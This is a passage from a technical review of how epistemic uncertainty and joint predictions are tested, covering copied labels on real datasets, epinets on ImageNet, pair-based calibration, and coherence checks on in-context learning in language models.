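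*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes variation due to the training data and training procedure from the gap between the true environment and the best model available. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance. They show that common forms of neural network regularization can cause substantial bias even when the network could represent the true environment. They find that each existing method captures only part of the variance.

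In a simulation, the tester can measure bias directly because the true probabilities are known. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes bias outside simulations as intractable in practice. It argues that an agent's uncertainty estimates can still be trusted locally if they meet a condition it calls epistemic calibration, which is stronger than ordinary calibration.

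## Testing on real data, where the environment cannot be resampled

In a simulation, the tester can draw new environments, compute each one's probabilities and sample another outcome at any input. The tester can do none of this with a real dataset, because its labels come from a single environment with unknown probabilities, and most datasets have only one label per input.

Without the environment's probabilities, the tester can't compute the KL-loss and has to use the joint log-loss, which includes an unknown amount of noise. The lack of a second label is a bigger problem, because in the coin examples only a second flip of the same coin could distinguish an agent that believed the coin was fair from one that believed it was one-sided.

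### Ten datasets in place of a simulation

In their paper on high-order predictions, Osband and colleagues adapted the Testbed's procedure to ten public datasets. Three are tabular (iris flowers, wines and German loan applicants) and seven contain images (five sets of handwritten characters, one of clothing, and CIFAR-10). Their training sets range from 120 to 240,000 examples. The researchers chose popular datasets that a small network with two hidden layers can learn, which ruled out ImageNet and language modelling.

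The datasets stand in for different environments, and random subsets of them for new training sets. Besides the full training sets, Osband and colleagues used subsets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. The small subsets matter because they leave a lot the agent doesn't know. For instance, ten random examples of handwritten digits leave out an average of 3.5 of the ten digits.

The test inputs come from dyadic sampling, so each sequence of ten contains only two different inputs. A dataset has no new label for each repetition, so the test copies the recorded one. It also assumes the recorded label had probability 1, which makes the KL-loss from the true environment equal to the joint log-loss.

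Osband and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a plain network predicts the labels in all ten datasets with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly chance. But a network can still reach 95% accuracy when one image in ten is ambiguous, with two equally likely labels. The assumption is also hard to believe for the wines, whose labels are quality scores, and for the loans, which can default because of events after the application.

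The seven Testbed agents were tuned separately for each dataset and training size. Their marginal predictions did not differ significantly, but their joint predictions differed a lot. Across the seven agents, average joint loss on real data correlated at 0.94 with the dyadic score on the simulated Testbed, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation was still high when only the full training sets were used, and it was significant on every dataset except iris.

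However, with only seven agents, the usual formula for a correlation between independent points gives an interval from 0.64 to 0.99, so the published interval probably doesn't account for the choice of agents. Tuning may also have affected the results, because a fixed dataset can't supply fresh problems for the final comparison, and the paper doesn't mention setting examples aside for tuning.

Osband and colleagues also compared many combinations of agent and settings, which gives more data points. Combinations that did better on the Testbed generally did better on real data too, and the relationship was stronger for joint predictions than for marginal ones. They don't recommend choosing settings by Testbed performance, but they say it works better than chance on average.

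These correlations show that the same agents tend to do well on both tests, perhaps partly because the tests share a flaw. In the Testbed, the tester draws a new label for each repetition, but at the lowest temperature nearly all of these labels match, as copies would. An agent that always expects repeated labels to match would therefore do well on real data and on the least noisy third of the Testbed, and do badly only on the noisier problems.

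### What copied labels reward

Suppose two agents each give a probability of 0.9 to one of two possible labels for an input. The noise agent predicts that a new label for the same input would be a fresh draw with the same odds. The ignorance agent predicts that every label for this input will be the same, but is only 90% confident which one. The table gives their losses, in nats, on ten labels for that input.

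| Ten labels for one input | Noise agent | Ignorance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the label that both agents favour | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| Copies of the other label | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Independent labels, average if the noise agent is right | 3.25 | infinite |
| Independent labels, average if the ignorance agent is right | 3.25 | 0.33 |

With copied labels, the noise agent loses ten times as much as the ignorance agent, whichever label the dataset recorded, even if the noise agent is right about the input. In that case, independent labels would reveal the ignorance agent's error, because 65% of such sequences contain both labels, and the ignorance agent gave those sequences a probability of zero.

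The same bias affects every agent. Let p be the probability that one of the agent's models gives to the recorded label, and let E stand for the average over the models. The agent's probability for τ copies of that label is E[p^τ], and

(E[p])^τ ≤ E[p^τ] ≤ E[p]

The left side is the probability from an agent whose models all agree, and the right side is the probability from one whose models are each certain. So among agents with the same marginal prediction at a single input, the one that attributes all its doubt to ignorance always gets the best score, and the one that attributes it all to noise always gets the worst.

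A designer could exploit this by modifying the agent, without teaching the network anything. For each different image in a sequence, the agent would draw one label from the network's marginal prediction and repeat it at every copy of the image. Its marginal predictions would not change, but its dyadic loss would be the sum of about two single losses instead of ten, which would cut a plain network's loss by 80%.

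In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a "cheating" agent could exploit the repeated images. They therefore also randomly cropped and flipped each copy, so that no two images in a sequence were identical, and got similar results. This makes cheating harder, since the agent has to recognize that two crops show the same picture. But all crops of a picture still share its one recorded label, so the test still favours agents that attribute their doubt to ignorance.

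If an environment's labels are free of noise, copying a label does no harm, because a second label would have matched the first. All remaining doubt is then due to ignorance, and the ignorance agent deserves its better score. But the test can't show whether the agent learned that these labels are noise-free or assumes this of every environment. The same problem arises when testing on a single coin that happens to be fair, where a stubborn agent scored perfectly by luck. Adding more datasets helps only if some have noisy labels and the test can penalize an agent for ignoring the noise.

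One way to avoid copying is to build sequences from different but similar inputs, each with its own recorded label. Wang and colleagues did something like this for regression by selecting batches with strongly correlated values. The result then depends on how the tester measures similarity.

### What single labels leave open

The lack of repeated labels also affects training, especially for methods like evidential networks. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that learning a distribution over probabilities by minimizing a loss on ordinary data has a basic problem.

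The two most obvious losses both have this problem. Log-loss on the network's average prediction depends only on the mean of the distribution, so it does not constrain the spread. Log-loss averaged over the distribution favours a spread of zero, as squared error did in the earlier example.

A more general argument covers any loss on single outcomes. Suppose the agent reports a distribution Q for the chance of heads, and L(Q, y) is its loss when the outcome is y. Consider all the coins for which the agent reports the same Q, and let m be their average true chance of heads. The average loss on these coins is

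m × L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × L(Q, tails)

The formula depends on the average of the true chances, m, but not on their spread. A set of fair coins and an even mixture of always-heads and always-tails coins both have m = 1/2, so any report has the same average loss on both sets. A report that is best for one set is therefore also best for the other, so no choice of L can reward the correct spread in both cases.

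*Pitfalls* notes that most methods have parameters, like the penalty in that example, that directly control the amount of uncertainty, which makes the result "arbitrary to a large extent". It adds that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth" because it is not a property of the data or of the process that generates them. This is true of a dataset by itself, but in a simulation with a stated prior, the posterior agent provides a correct answer.

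In the argument above, the agent can't tell the coins apart and knows nothing else about them. If the agent also assumes that similar inputs have similar chances, single labels at twenty nearby inputs are almost as informative as twenty labels at one input. Ensembles with prior functions and Bayesian methods depend on such assumptions. On real data with single labels, much of an agent's epistemic uncertainty therefore comes from its designer's assumptions, which can only partly be checked against the dataset.

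### Independent labels for the same input

A second independent label removes this obstacle, and even a few pairs can be informative. Suppose the noise agent and the ignorance agent both give one label a probability of 0.9 on each of 16 inputs, and two people label each input. If the ignorance agent is right, the two labels always agree. If the noise agent is right, they disagree 18% of the time, so all 16 pairs would agree only about 4% of the time.

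Pairs also measure the cases in between. For inputs with two possible labels, the earlier formula for two coin flips lets the tester estimate the variance v of the true chances from their average m:

v = m(1 − m) − (share of pairs that disagree) / 2

If m is 0.9 and 10% of the pairs disagree, v is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so 44% of the total variance of 0.09 comes from differences between inputs that the agent fails to distinguish, and the rest is noise.

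Johnson and colleagues train a model by minimizing the joint log-loss at order two, where the same input appears twice, with a separate label each time. Their result about variances, described earlier, also covers covariances between labels. They call a model *second-order calibrated* if it gets both the averages and these covariances right. A tester can check this by applying the standard calibration tools to pairs.

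The method would fail if the second label were copied from the first, because a model trained on such pairs would learn that the two always match. For a label with a probability of 0.9, it would then estimate the epistemic variance as 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, the largest value possible for that probability, however noisy the real labels were.

In a one-dimensional example with a large training set, Johnson and colleagues show that standard methods can fail when their assumptions are wrong. An ensemble and a Gaussian process both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region they fitted badly, while an evidential network gave high estimates in a region it fitted well. The pair method's uncertainty estimates matched its actual error even where it fitted badly.

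"Experts Don't Cheat" also tests the pair method on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of CIFAR-10 images that were each labeled by many people. It reports that the method's variance estimates were well calibrated there and better than those of several existing methods. The method needed only small changes to the data format and the network's output layer.

Unlike comparison with the posterior agent's predictions, second-order calibration requires no prior over environments, which is a major advantage on real data. But it constrains only averages over groups of inputs, so a model that ignores most of the input can meet it by correctly reporting a large variance. In this form, it also covers only repeated labels for one input and doesn't test whether the model represents its uncertainty about different inputs as related.

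With more than two labels per input, the tester can check more than the variance. Ahdritz and colleagues found that even a few labels per input can usefully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The data their method needs grows with the number of classes to the power k, the number of labels per input. With ten classes, this factor is 100 for pairs of labels and 10 billion for sets of ten. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is a million for pairs.

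Scoring a finished agent is much easier, because the joint log-loss uses only the probability the agent assigns to the labels people gave. With a dataset like CIFAR-10H, a tester could choose two images and use a different person's label at each repetition. This dyadic test would avoid copied labels and penalize the ignorance agent on ambiguous images.

Collecting repeated labels for the same input costs money that could pay for labelling more inputs, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave this trade-off as an open question. They mention crowd-sourcing and model distillation as cases where repeated labels are easy to obtain. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, which can label the same input many times.

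Repeated human labels also change the agent's task to predicting what a random person would say about the image, which may differ from what the image shows. If everyone mistakes a certain wolf for a dog, all the labels agree, and an agent that is certain of "dog" gets a perfect score. The labels also have to be independent. Asking one person twice would mostly measure memory, with much the same effect as copying the first label.

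### The epinet on ImageNet

The largest published joint scores on images come from copied labels. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data. They then fixed the ResNets' weights, added an epinet, and trained it for nine passes. The epinet's fixed random part included small convolutional networks that process the image directly.

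Adding the epinet barely changed the quality of the ResNet's marginal predictions, but it made the joint predictions far better than those of an ensemble of 100 ResNets. The combined network had fewer parameters than two members of the ensemble, and drawing 1,000 models from the epinet took less than half of the total computation. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar.

The epinet also beat four other methods, which Osband and colleagues tuned for joint loss without letting marginal loss get worse than published values. The best of the four came close to the ensemble of 100. This was surprising because that method models label noise that varies from one input to another.

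The bias from copied labels may explain that result. The noise method adds random numbers to the network's outputs, and Osband and colleagues note that its formula is a special case of an epinet's. If the tester uses one draw of the random numbers for a whole sequence, the copies of an image share the same noise. The noise then affects the joint prediction as ignorance would, which improves the test score.

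Dividing the outputs by a temperature below 1 after training, which makes each sampled model more certain, also improved the epinet's score, most of all in joint loss. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted models, which assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the recorded label. Its joint loss on ten copies is 1.75 nats. If a lower temperature pushes the probabilities to 1 and 0, the loss drops to 0.69 nats, although the marginal prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

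A less troubling explanation is also possible, because Osband and colleagues trained these networks with label smoothing, which sets a target of about 0.9 for the recorded class even when the image is clear. A lower temperature may partly undo this smoothing. Most ImageNet photographs probably do have one clear label, in which case attributing uncertainty to ignorance is usually right.

The ImageNet results are therefore good evidence that the epinet assigns a high probability to repeated labels matching, and that the ensemble assigns a much lower one. They are weaker evidence that the epinet can distinguish an ambiguous photograph from one it hasn't learned to recognize. Testing that would require several independent labels for each photograph, and some photographs that people label differently.

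### Images unlike the training data

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained networks on three harder collections. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool a ResNet. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ordinary test images, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes.

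On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the epinet's joint loss was much lower than that of the plain ResNets and of ensembles with up to 30 members. But adding the epinet to a ResNet left accuracy about the same on both datasets, and below 10% on ImageNet-A. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are a useful tool but "far from the complete solution".

Copied labels exaggerate differences between agents most where the models are most often wrong. Suppose a plain network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on each of two photographs. Over ten copies in total, its log loss is 46 nats. The modified agent described above, which repeats one random label per image, has a loss of only 9.2 nats with the same marginal predictions. The size of the epinet's advantage on ImageNet-A is therefore a poor measure of how much better it models these photographs.

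The advantage may still reflect something useful. The photographs in ImageNet-A have correct labels that a better classifier could learn, so doubt about them should count as ignorance, and an agent that recognizes this would have a reason to collect more data. Lu and colleagues tested only one set of trained networks, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary with retraining.

### Choosing what to label

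For language models, the evidence comes from active learning, in which a model chooses its own training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They measured how many labels the model needed under active learning, but did not report any joint losses.

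At each step, the algorithm examined 40 candidate texts and trained on the four with the highest priority. One rule gave priority to texts on which the epinet's sampled models disagreed most. With this rule, BERT needed half as many labels to match a carefully tuned baseline that trained on random examples, averaged over the classification tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

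Two other rules used only marginal predictions, choosing texts with high entropy or with a small gap between the two most probable classes. BERT without an epinet never reached the baseline's final accuracy on the largest task under either rule. Osband and colleagues suggest that the rules waste effort on noisy examples, which look uncertain however much the model learns.

Other results complicate this explanation. Choosing texts by the epinet's marginal uncertainty also beat the baseline, though by less than choosing them by disagreement. The task has few noisy labels, so the two criteria usually selected the same texts. An ensemble and dropout also needed clearly fewer labels than the baseline, although neither had improved on a plain network's joint predictions in the Testbed.

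The priorities also use only part of a joint prediction, because they measure disagreement about one text at a time. An agent could rank every text correctly without knowing which texts are related, and might then choose four nearly identical sentences when labeling one would have settled the other three. Performance in active learning is evidence that an agent's uncertainty is useful for a particular purpose, but like regret, it also depends on the rule for choosing.

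### What the common substitutes measure

Joint scores are difficult to obtain on real data, so researchers often use measures that need at most one label per input. The most common is *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. This measure can't distinguish the noise agent from the ignorance agent.

Calibration error can be misleading about ensembles, even as a measure of marginal predictions. On ImageNet-C, Lu and colleagues found that larger ensembles had better marginal log-loss but worse calibration. They cite earlier work that found the same pattern and corrected it by rescaling the outputs with a lower temperature. This kind of rescaling can repair calibration without the agent learning anything about what it does not know.

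Calibration error does detect severe overconfidence. On ImageNet-A, the networks' average confidence was between 34% and 42%, but the epinet's accuracy was below 10%, so its calibration error must have been at least 24 percentage points. Lu and colleagues describe this level of confidence as reasonable because the networks rarely gave wrong answers with near certainty.

*Out-of-distribution detection* tests whether an agent is more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. On ImageNet-O, Lu and colleagues classed an image as unfamiliar if the highest class probability was low. All the networks did poorly, and the epinet was only slightly better than random guessing. The plain ResNets and the ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar objects than about ordinary test images.

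This is a serious practical failure, but the score again uses only marginal predictions, so it does not measure the quality of the epinet's joint predictions. The task also tests whether a model can tell where an input came from, whereas epistemic uncertainty is about which outcome the input will produce. For ImageNet-O, none of the available classes is correct, so there is no right outcome on which to score a joint prediction.

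An agent that represents its epistemic uncertainty perfectly could even fail such a test. Suppose the familiar inputs are one-sided coins that the agent has never flipped, and the unfamiliar input is a coin of a new design with a reliable certificate that it is fair. The agent has high epistemic uncertainty about the familiar coins and none about the new one, so a detector that flags high epistemic uncertainty would flag the familiar coins instead of the new one.

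In *selective prediction*, the agent may decline to answer some questions, and the tester measures its accuracy on the rest. The cause of the doubt usually doesn't matter here, because an answer with a 90% chance of being right is equally good whether the remaining 10% is noise or ignorance. Suppose the agent can call either a coin it knows is fair or one that always lands on the same side, which is 90% likely to be heads. It should call the second, because choosing the coin with less epistemic uncertainty would raise its error rate from 10% to 50%.

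The cause of a low probability does matter when a question has many acceptable answers. A language model may give a sentence a low probability because there are many other good replies, or because the sentence is probably false. Johnson and colleagues define a *statistical hallucination* as a response that the true process would never produce, and use pair predictions to decide which responses to reject.

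Let m be the model's probability for a response, and c its probability for the same response after seeing it once as an independent answer. If the model is calibrated on pairs, then among the inputs it can't tell apart,

share of inputs for which the response is a hallucination ≤ 1 − m/c

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average squared true probability of the response is m × c. If a response has a probability of 0.01 and stays at 0.01 after the model is given it once, the bound is zero, so the response is one of many valid answers. If the probability rises to 0.5, the response could be a hallucination for up to 98% of those inputs. A rule based on marginal probabilities would treat the two responses alike, because both have a marginal probability of 0.01.

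## Testing models that learn from their prompt

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. If the prompt contains examples of a task, the model can often use them to predict the next outcome without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In the terms used so far, the examples are the training data, and the agent is the model together with its prompt.

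This makes a joint test much easier to run. Each new training set requires only a new prompt, whereas in the Testbed it requires training a new agent. The joint probability can also be computed directly, because by the chain rule it is the product of the model's predictions for each outcome given the earlier ones. The tester records the probability the model assigns to a test outcome, adds that outcome to the prompt, and repeats this for the next one. This method doesn't average over sampled models, so it avoids the bias from drawing too few of them.

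The score is also more informative about learning for a sequence model than for an ordinary network. A sequence model learns from outcomes added to its prompt, so its joint prediction contains the updates it would actually make.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After n flips with k heads, the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). For three heads in a row, feeding the outcomes back gives

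1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

which is twice the probability for a fair coin. For heads, heads, tails, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For tails, heads, heads, it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12.

With a language model, the tester first has to turn text into outcomes. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) point out that some models split "tails" into two tokens. They multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each word and rescale the results so that heads and tails add up to one. If a company doesn't provide its model's token probabilities, the tester has to estimate each prediction from repeated answers, and 100 answers per flip still leave a standard error of up to 0.05.

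### Checks that need no prior

Some checks don't require knowing the right prior. They apply to *exchangeable* data, where the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with flips of a single coin. On such data, a coherent predictor must give the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in order.

Suppose the model generates the next flip and the tester adds it to the prompt. The model's prediction for the following flip must also stay the same on average, because the generated flip contains no new information about the coin. This is the *martingale property*. After one head, for example, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3. This rises to 3/4 if it generates another head and falls to 1/2 if it generates a tail, so the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

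The table shows the results of both checks for four predictors. The short-memory predictor starts, like the ideal one, with a count of one head and one tail, but halves both counts before adding each new flip. The hasty predictor matches the ideal one for the first two flips, but after two heads it gives a third head a probability of 90%.

| Predictor | Heads, heads, tails | Tails, heads, heads | Chance of heads after one head | Average after one more generated flip |
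|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Short-memory | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Hasty | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Fair-flip | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The short-memory predictor doesn't drift, but its predictions depend on the order of the flips. The hasty predictor fails both checks, although its next prediction depends only on how many heads and tails came before. Shuffling the prompt and seeing whether the next prediction changes is therefore not enough to test for exchangeability. When there are only two possible outcomes, predictions that depend only on the counts and never drift are always exchangeable.

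The fair-flip predictor passes both checks without learning anything, so the remaining check measures how much the model's uncertainty shrinks as the prompt grows. The tester generates many long continuations of the same prompt and computes the share of heads in each. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an exchangeable predictor behaves like a Bayesian with some prior, and the share of heads in an endless continuation is a draw from its posterior. For the ideal predictor, these shares have a standard deviation of 0.104 after ten heads and ten tails and 0.016 after 500 of each. For the fair-flip predictor, the shares all approach one half as the continuations get longer, whatever the prompt.

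The short-memory predictor fails this check in the opposite way. A few identical flips in a row make another so probable that every continuation eventually becomes all heads or all tails. The shares of heads in its continuations therefore end up as far apart as possible, even if the prompt contains a thousand flips.

### Models trained on sampled environments

If a designer trains a sequence model on data from simulated environments, the prior is known and the KL-loss applies in full. The designer draws many environments, generates a sequence from each, and trains one model to predict every outcome from the earlier ones. The total loss along a sequence equals the joint log-loss, so the model trains on the same score that the test uses, unlike an ordinary network, which trains on one outcome at a time.

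*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) shows how this loss controls the quality of the model's uncertainty about the environment. In one example, a patient answers questions about their mental health. A conventional Bayesian model needs a variable for the patient's mental state, which nobody can observe, whereas a sequence model only has to predict the answers to unasked questions. The variation between its generated continuations represents uncertainty about the patient. Ye and Namkoong describe their contribution as conceptual and use deliberately simple examples.

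They also prove that, for test environments outside the prior, an exchangeable model's average loss per outcome approaches that of the closest environment it allows for, under regularity conditions. So a wrong prior adds less to the average loss as the prompt gets longer, but the model can't learn an environment unlike any it allows for.

Test results also depend on how the tester gets predictions from the model. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares *multi-step inference*, which adds each outcome to the prompt before predicting the next, with *one-step inference*, which predicts every outcome from the original prompt and multiplies the results. If the model's predictions are correct, one-step inference increases the expected loss by the sum of the mutual information between each outcome and the earlier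 ones.

With an empty prompt, one-step inference turns the posterior agent into the fair-flip agent. Over ten flips of the coin with an unknown chance of heads, this worsens its joint score by 1.08 nats, the difference between the two agents. A perfectly trained model can therefore get a poor joint score if the tester never feeds the outcomes back.

The same mistake can make Thompson sampling fail, because it needs a random draw of an arm's average reward. Multi-step inference gets this draw by generating a long series of rewards and averaging them. One-step inference uses a single generated reward, which includes noise. Suppose one arm always pays 0, and another pays 0.5 on average with a noise standard deviation of 1. Even a model that has learned this perfectly will generate a negative reward for the second arm 31% of the time. The agent then chooses the first arm and loses 0.5 on average,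 and more data never fixes this. Mittal and colleagues prove that regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Mittal and colleagues trained one transformer (the network design behind most language models) for each of two arms with normally distributed rewards. Multi-step inference had up to 60% less regret than single-step inference over 100 steps, averaged over 1,000 problems. In an active-learning task where noise varied between inputs, it needed nearly ten times fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. Both results come from simulations in which the training environments matched the test environments. Mittal and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues had already proposed generating several steps ahead for Thompson sampling.

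Several groups tried to build exchangeability into the transformer by letting all the examples in the prompt attend to each other, so that reordering them leaves the next prediction unchanged. Mittal and colleagues point out that this invariance doesn't guarantee exchangeability, for the same reason that the hasty predictor fails. On simulated data, the order-invariant design did no better than a standard transformer, in which each example attends only to earlier ones. On sequences longer than those in training, the standard design was about 10% better. It also needed up to 20% less data to learn and less computation to generate long continuations.

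This partly conflicts with Ye and Namkoong, who had found that changing which examples attend to each other greatly improved the model's approximate posterior, with 41 times fewer parameters. They compared this change with other ways of encouraging exchangeability, such as training on shuffled data. Both studies used simple synthetic problems. Choosing one of these architectures isn't currently enough to ensure coherence, so it makes sense to run the checks on the finished model.

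### Language models and unknown priors

A general language model's prior comes from an enormous amount of text rather than from an experimenter's choice, and the model may not treat the examples in a prompt as flips of a single coin. A poor score under a uniform prior might therefore only mean that the model has a different prior.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) avoided much of this problem by testing coherence. They used coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and told the models that the flips were independent draws from the same distribution. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 (in two sizes), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which now have successors.

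From each prompt, they generated 200 continuations and compared the share of heads in the first half with the share in the second. They also compared how often two neighbouring flips both landed heads with how often this happened for flips further apart. For an exchangeable predictor, the probability of two heads is m² + v however far apart the flips are, so this comparison tests whether the model's predictions imply a consistent variance as well as a consistent mean. They ran an ideal predictor with a uniform prior through the same procedure to see how much variation to expect from chance.

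With 50 flips in the prompt and 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, the models deviated more often. With normally distributed numbers instead of flips, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task with symptoms and diseases described in words.

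The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 about a fair coin shrank too slowly as the prompt grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closest to the ideal rate. This check used short continuations, which exaggerate uncertainty. After 50 heads and 50 tails, for example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.049, but the ideal predictor's share of heads in another 50 flips has a standard deviation of 0.086. Falck and colleagues therefore compared the models with an ideal predictor over continuations of the same length.

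Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is right if "Bayesian" means exact inference, but the size of the errors matters too. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each flip will do so at least once in 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and remove outlying continuations, but occasional breakdowns may still cause some of the drift. The good results on short coin sequences suggest that some of these models could make reasonable joint predictions of a few flips.

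The drift tests could also miss some errors. Falck and colleagues shuffled the flips in the prompt before generating each continuation, so errors that depend on the order of the flips tend to average out. The short-memory predictor would pass a check for a change in the average, since its predictions don't drift.

### Coin flips and short memories

Gupta and colleagues found evidence of short memory in a different set of models, including Gemma 2, Phi-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. They generated 100 coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. They fitted a predictor that multiplies its old counts by γ before adding each flip. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and the short-memory predictor in the table uses 0.5.

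The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The total weight of past flips is at most 1/(1 − γ), so these values correspond to remembering about 1.4 and 11 flips. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally shortens a model's memory. This holds for Gemma and Llama in their results, but Mistral's γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

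Forgetting can be reasonable here, because the coin changed halfway through. A Bayesian who thought this possible would also give recent flips more weight. But a memory of one or two flips is much too short for a coin that changes once in 100 flips. Testing whether the models forget when they shouldn't would require fitting the factor on flips of an unchanging coin.

All the models also started out favouring heads across 50 ways of asking about a coin flip. Telling the models without instruction tuning that a coin was biased had little effect, and they kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Example flips helped more. Even three in the prompt clearly improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, though 100 didn't make them fully accurate. The Pythia model with 12 billion parameters mostly did worse than smaller Pythia models at using the examples.

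Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to bad priors rather than bad updates, but the low values of γ make this explanation hard to accept for every model. They also compare each next-flip prediction with the correct one separately, so they don't give a joint score.

A more recent test, *BayesBench* (2026), gives models 100 flips, one at a time, from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. It compares each prediction with the ideal prediction under a uniform prior. As models saw more flips, their predictions for the three coins moved further apart, more clearly for larger models. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became overconfident, giving probabilities near 0% or 100%.

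A different prior could explain the smaller models' caution. Most real coins are nearly fair, and someone whose prior is equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails would give heads a probability of only 62.5% after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips. But no plausible prior for an unchanging coin would lead to near certainty about the next flip after such a mixed sequence. So with a long prompt, overconfidence is stronger evidence of a mistake than caution is.

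The overconfidence could come partly from the prompt's wording, "Predict the next flip". The best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model trained to give correct answers might put nearly all its probability on "heads" without representing the coin as nearly always landing heads. To separate these explanations, a tester could ask for a probability instead, or present the flips as a plain record for the model to continue.

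Using such answers as probabilities would give a high log-loss. On a sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 99% throughout has a joint log-loss of 116 nats, compared with 58 for the ideal predictor and 69 for the fair-flip predictor, which learns nothing. A test like *BayesBench* already collects the predictions needed for this score, so computing it takes only an extra sum.

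### Choices instead of probabilities

In bandit-style tests, a language model has to act on what it has learned. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons. One of them shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to say which one is biased. These presses earn nothing, so the player doesn't have to choose between gaining information and earning reward.

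The exact posterior is easy to compute. Before any presses, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. A single red raises the pressed button's chance to 37.5%, while a single green lowers it to 6.25%. Guiomar and colleagues could therefore separate two sources of failure. *Inference loss* is the success a player loses by not choosing the most probable button at the end. *Sampling loss* is the success lost by collecting less useful evidence than the best strategy would.

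The best strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. The human players succeeded in about 61%, as did the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini. In eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, or a similar contrast, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but sampling loss by only 3.0. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than the human players.

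Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, and after 15 rounds its final choice had an average posterior probability of 52%. With extended reasoning, the average rose to 80%. Results from models that answer immediately may therefore be of little use for predicting how the same models perform when they can reason first.

A model that is 40% sure and one that is 95% sure can pick the same button, so the game can't detect overconfidence unless the overconfidence changes the model's final choice. Joint scoring would detect it, but this is harder when the model reasons at length before answering. The probability of an answer then depends on the reasoning the model happens to write, so the tester has to average over many runs to estimate a single prediction.

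*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) gave models only verbal feedback, such as telling them that they had earned a token. It tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2. According to the paper, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling.

These results are hard to trust because the published numbers are inconsistent. The test had 500 runs of 25 choices, and the better of the two arms gave a token 65% of the time. Always choosing that arm would yield about 8,125 tokens, but the paper reports 11,150 for Qwen3-4B. This is exactly 89.2% of the 12,500 choices, so the figure apparently counts choices of the best arm, not tokens. Random choice also reportedly found the best arm only 31.8% of the time, although with two arms it should do so half the time. The 31.8% would fit an average over games with two to five arms, which the paper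 also describes, so the comparison may mix different games.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

When a model's probabilities are not available, researchers often ask the same question many times and treat the spread of the answers as uncertainty. But this measures only the marginal prediction, which is the same for a fair coin and for a coin that always lands on the same side when nobody knows which side. The tester has to add the first answer to the prompt before asking for the next flip to distinguish the two.

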